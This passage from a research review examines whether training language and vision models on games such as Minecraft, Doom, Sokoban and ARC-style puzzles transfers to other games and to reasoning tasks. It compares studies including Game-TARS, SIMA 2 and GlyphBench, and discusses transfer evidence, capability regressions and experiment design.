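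B also has to contain different games from A, not just new rounds of the same ones. In *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on nine browser games, using the game software from Ouyang and colleagues' GameWorld benchmark. For each game, they wrote an expert program that read the game's internal data, played well, and later graded the model's moves. The trained model succeeded in 57.8% of attempts, about 40 percentage points more than the best open model without this training. Qwen3.5-397B, about a hundred times larger, had succeeded only 16% of the time when the researchers tried using it to collect examples of good play.

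But these scores come from new rounds of the same nine games, so they measure the effect of targeted training. With enough of that training, a small model can beat a far larger one that wasn't trained on the games.

### Game-TARS

ByteDance built Game-TARS to play games with a keyboard and mouse, and trained it on more than 500 billion tokens, about 233 billion of them from some 500 games (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Game-TARS*). For part of the game data, players said aloud what they were thinking, so that the model could learn when to reason as well as what to press. Most of the non-game data consisted of captions and questions about images and videos, along with records of agents writing code, using software and doing research.

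The researchers then tested a small version on four 3D browser games it had not seen. It beat first-time players at two of them, a jumping game and a flying game. In *Doom*, it outscored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps.

These results show that Game-TARS can play games outside its training set, but not how much its game training helped. The experiments compared it with people and other companies' models, rather than with the same model before it practised games. GPT-5 also had no comparable practice in steering with small mouse movements, so Game-TARS may have won through better control rather than a better ability to work out a new game. An experiment on when the model should reason supports this explanation for *Doom*, where the model scored 13.2 without reasoning and 7.2 when it reasoned before every action. In *2048*, a number puzzle, reasoning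 before every action more than doubled its score.

Game-TARS also completed 72% of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects in *Minecraft*, compared with 42% for the best earlier agent. The tasks and starting worlds were new, but the model had trained extensively on *Minecraft* play, so this was not a test on an unseen game.

*Minecraft* nevertheless provides the paper's best evidence of transfer. When Wang and colleagues added 200 billion tokens from other games to the training data, success in *Minecraft* rose from 42% to 65%. Adding images, videos and records of other kinds of agents raised it to 72%. Other games seem to have taught the model something useful in *Minecraft*, though some of the gain may simply come from more training. Adding 200 billion tokens of non-game data instead would have been a useful comparison.

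### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. The agent sees only the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "Gather wood". It trained mostly on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments, then practised in the same ten worlds by reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind held *Minecraft* out of training for testing.

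DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on 50 types of *Minecraft* task and on *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of the *Minecraft* types, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two. In both games, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. First-time players completed about 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample of the *ASKA* tasks. DeepMind says SIMA 2 is approaching their level but warns against a direct comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time, while the agent mostly failed by exploring badly.

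SIMA 1 was not built on Gemini, so SIMA 2 could owe its lead over SIMA 1 to what Gemini had already learned from text about *Minecraft*. DeepMind tested Gemini without game training only on the ten training worlds, where Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. If untrained Gemini does as poorly in *Minecraft*, its knowledge would be of little use there until game training taught it to act. This is a likely explanation, and running untrained Gemini on the two held-out games would test it.

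Much of what carried over was probably the ability to move, aim and use menus in a 3D world. *ASKA* is also similar to the training games, which include *Valheim*, another Viking survival game. SIMA 2 receives an instruction for each task, so it does not have to discover the goal itself, as systems tested on ARC-AGI-3 must.

The training also made the model worse at other tasks. Relative to the original Gemini model, its score fell by 8% on a programming test, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on graduate-level science questions. DeepMind had mixed ordinary training data with the game recordings to prevent such losses. It calls the remaining losses a minor regression, but that understates the loss of a fifth of the model's science score.

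### Training on games to improve other abilities

Other researchers use games mainly to train reasoning. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on two simple games. One was a two-player version of *Snake*, and in the other the model had to say how far an object had been rotated.

They then tried the model on seven Atari games it had not been trained on. It scored higher than the base model in five, the same in *Pong*, and lower in *Breakout*, where the score fell from 9 points to 0. The paper reports that the total score nearly doubled, but 700 of the 998 extra points came from *Ms. Pacman*, where points are plentiful, so the number of games in which the model improved is a better summary.

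Outside games, its score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on visual mathematics and from 54.9% to 81.7% on questions about scenes made of simple 3D shapes. Its score on general vision tests stayed at about 72%. When Xie and colleagues instead rewarded random moves in *Snake*, the average score on mathematics, geometry and the 3D scenes hardly changed, so practice with the answer format was not enough to produce the gains. When they trained the model to copy good moves instead of rewarding it for finding them, its mathematics score fell to 38.0%.

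SIMA 2, which also learned mostly by imitation, got worse at mathematics too. Imitation may transfer less well because a model can succeed by copying moves without improving the reasoning that leads to them.

*Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), from a project later renamed Game-RL, used a wider range of games, 30 in all. The researchers used the games' code to generate about 140,000 questions, such as where the player in *Sokoban* will stand after a series of moves. They trained four models on questions about some of the games and tested them on questions about the others. The models answered one question at a time and never played, so the study measures reasoning about games rather than exploration.

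| Model | Gain on training games | Gain on unseen games | Share carried over | Gain on general vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.3 points | 3.4 points | 54% | 2.3 points |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.2 points | 3.8 points | 53% | 2.0 points |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 11.7 points | 3.0 points | 25% | 1.0 point |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.6 points | 1.2 points | 18% | 1.4 points |

All four models improved on unseen games, but at most about half as much as on the training games. Even after training, none answered more than 31% of the questions about unseen games correctly, compared with 82% for people.

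*lmgame-Bench* reports transfer to tasks that require a series of actions. Reinforcement learning on *Sokoban* or *Tetris* improved a model's play in other games. It also helped with Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find a product that fits a description. The WebShop result is the most interesting because the task looks nothing like the grid puzzles used in training.

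### How much of the gain needs games

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful comparison between training on games and other kinds of training. The researchers used the same learning method to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies and the base model on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of algebra, logic and other puzzles whose answers a program can check.

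| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Game training added 7.4 points, but mathematics training added 6.3, so most of the gain did not require games. The 1.2-point difference is larger than one would expect from the choice of problems alone. But the researchers trained only one model on each subject, and repeating the training might reverse the order.

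The earlier studies mostly fit this pattern. In the tests with 3D shapes, a model that other researchers had trained on mathematics gained 24 points, almost as much as the 27 that Xie and colleagues got from games. On geometry, however, the mathematics-trained model scored 28.4%, below the base model's 44.8%, while the game-trained model scored 57.1%. The mathematics-trained model's score was low because it got only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests. Tong and colleagues found that training on game questions raised general vision scores by 2.4 points, while training on two sets of mathematics questions raised them by 1.6 and 1.9. Much of what transfers may be a habit that any problem with a checkable answer can teach, such as working through the steps before answering.

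Learning to finish answers within the token limit could also explain some of the gain on Reasoning Gym, but probably only a small part. Game training limited the model to 4,096 tokens per turn, which could have taught it to write more concisely, and the test counts unfinished answers as wrong. A higher limit on the test should remove this advantage, but the gain only fell from 9.2 points with a limit of about 8,000 tokens to 7.4 points with about 32,000.

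The gains did not extend to harder or more practical work. On recent competition mathematics, the game-trained model scored 78.4% and the base model 78.6%. On one set of real software repairs, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% after game training, and on another it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Both changes could be due to chance. Within Reasoning Gym, the largest gain was on puzzles in the style of ARC Prize's earlier tests, where the score rose by nearly 15 points with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Like the training games, these puzzles use grids of symbols.

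### From small models to frontier models

The models in these reinforcement-learning experiments have eight billion parameters or fewer, and several began with low scores. They could gain a lot from learning to track positions on a grid or to check a move before making it. A frontier model has probably already learned these habits from long training on mathematics and code, so training on the same games might not improve it at all.

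Results from *GlyphBench* suggest that greater general ability can improve play at least as much as training on games. Game training raised the small model's average result by 0.31 on new rounds of its 100 tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching to Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model, raised the average by 0.44 across all 303 standard tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, and Alibaba may also have trained the larger model on games. But Ouyang and colleagues also concluded from their browser games that a model's play largely reflects its general strengths.

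On the other hand, larger models could benefit more from training, as in Ning and colleagues' experiment, where only the larger model benefited. A small model may lack the capacity to learn a strategy that works across games, or to carry one out over hundreds of moves. If so, small-model experiments understate what a company can achieve by training a frontier model on far more games. The studies to date don't settle whether training a frontier model on some games would make it better at others.

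### When targeted training teaches a general skill

Training a model for a particular benchmark can teach it skills that transfer to other tasks, as Ning expected would happen with ARC-AGI-3. A company could train a model on thousands of puzzle games to do well on the benchmark, and the model could learn to investigate unfamiliar systems in the process.

Training on more games makes a model more likely to learn habits that work across games. If a model plays 10,000 practice rounds, spread evenly over *N* games, a trick that works in only one game can earn a reward in 10,000/*N* of those rounds, while a habit that works in every game can earn one in all 10,000.

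| Number of games | Rounds in which a one-game trick can help | Rounds in which a general habit can help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

A model trained on four games has plenty of opportunity to learn each game's tricks, while one trained on 1,000 has more to gain from habits such as trying an action, noting what changed and dropping a guess that fails. *Stratagem* (2026) describes the same contrast in card games, where a model rewarded only for winning may learn that a king beats a queen, which is useless elsewhere, or may learn to list the possible cases and calculate the expected result. The paper proposes an extra reward for transferable reasoning.

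However, a thousand games can still share a format. If all of them use a 64-by-64 grid, learning to read that grid helps in every game. StochasticGoose's preference for actions that change the screen would also help in most of them, without any understanding of the goal. Varying the rules therefore encourages general skill only within whatever the games have in common.

Tong and colleagues tested how the variety of games in training affects a three-billion-parameter model. They kept the training set at about 5,000 questions and drew them from 4, 10 or 20 games. The model trained on 20 games improved most, by 1.8 points on unseen games and 1.2 on general vision tests, despite having only about 250 training questions per game. The gains are small, but the comparison is fair because the amount of training stayed the same.

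It is harder to predict which games will improve a model's play at others. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) found that models sometimes improved more at a game by training on other games than by training on the game itself. Training on spatial and exploration games transferred best. The researchers also compared how training on each game had changed the models' weights, but similarities between these changes were almost no use for predicting which games would help one another.

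To find out what a model learned from imitations of ARC-AGI-3, researchers would have to test it at increasing distances from the training games.

| What the training taught | Hidden ARC-AGI-3 games | Games with similar rules but a different display | Games with new rules and a different display | Unfamiliar software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the grid | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
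| Common puzzle mechanics | Gain | Gain | Little gain | No gain |
| Working out unknown rules and goals | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

The result in the bottom row would be good evidence of a general skill, especially if the gains grew with the number of training games and the same amount of mathematics training did not produce them. The model should also need fewer actions to discover a rule, because a higher score alone could come from better planning once it knows the rules.

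Researchers have found parts of this pattern in small models. Training on more varied games helped more, and the models also improved on unseen games, reasoning puzzles and, in *lmgame-Bench*, a simulated shop. None of these experiments measured whether the trained model discovers unknown rules with fewer actions. Training on mathematics also produced much of the same benefit on several of the tests outside games, though not on geometry.

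No published study seems to train a model on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 and then test it on tasks unlike puzzle games. The closest precedent comes from the earlier ARC tests. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks. One of them, NVARC, used 3.26 million training samples and solved 27.64% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a model of at most four billion parameters. The test tasks were also ARC puzzles, so the score does not measure whether this training helps with other kinds of tasks.

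AI companies are in the best position to fill this gap. If a company trains a frontier model on games, it can save a copy from just before that training and give both versions the same unrelated tests. Publishing both sets of scores would show how widely the training helped, without revealing which games were used.
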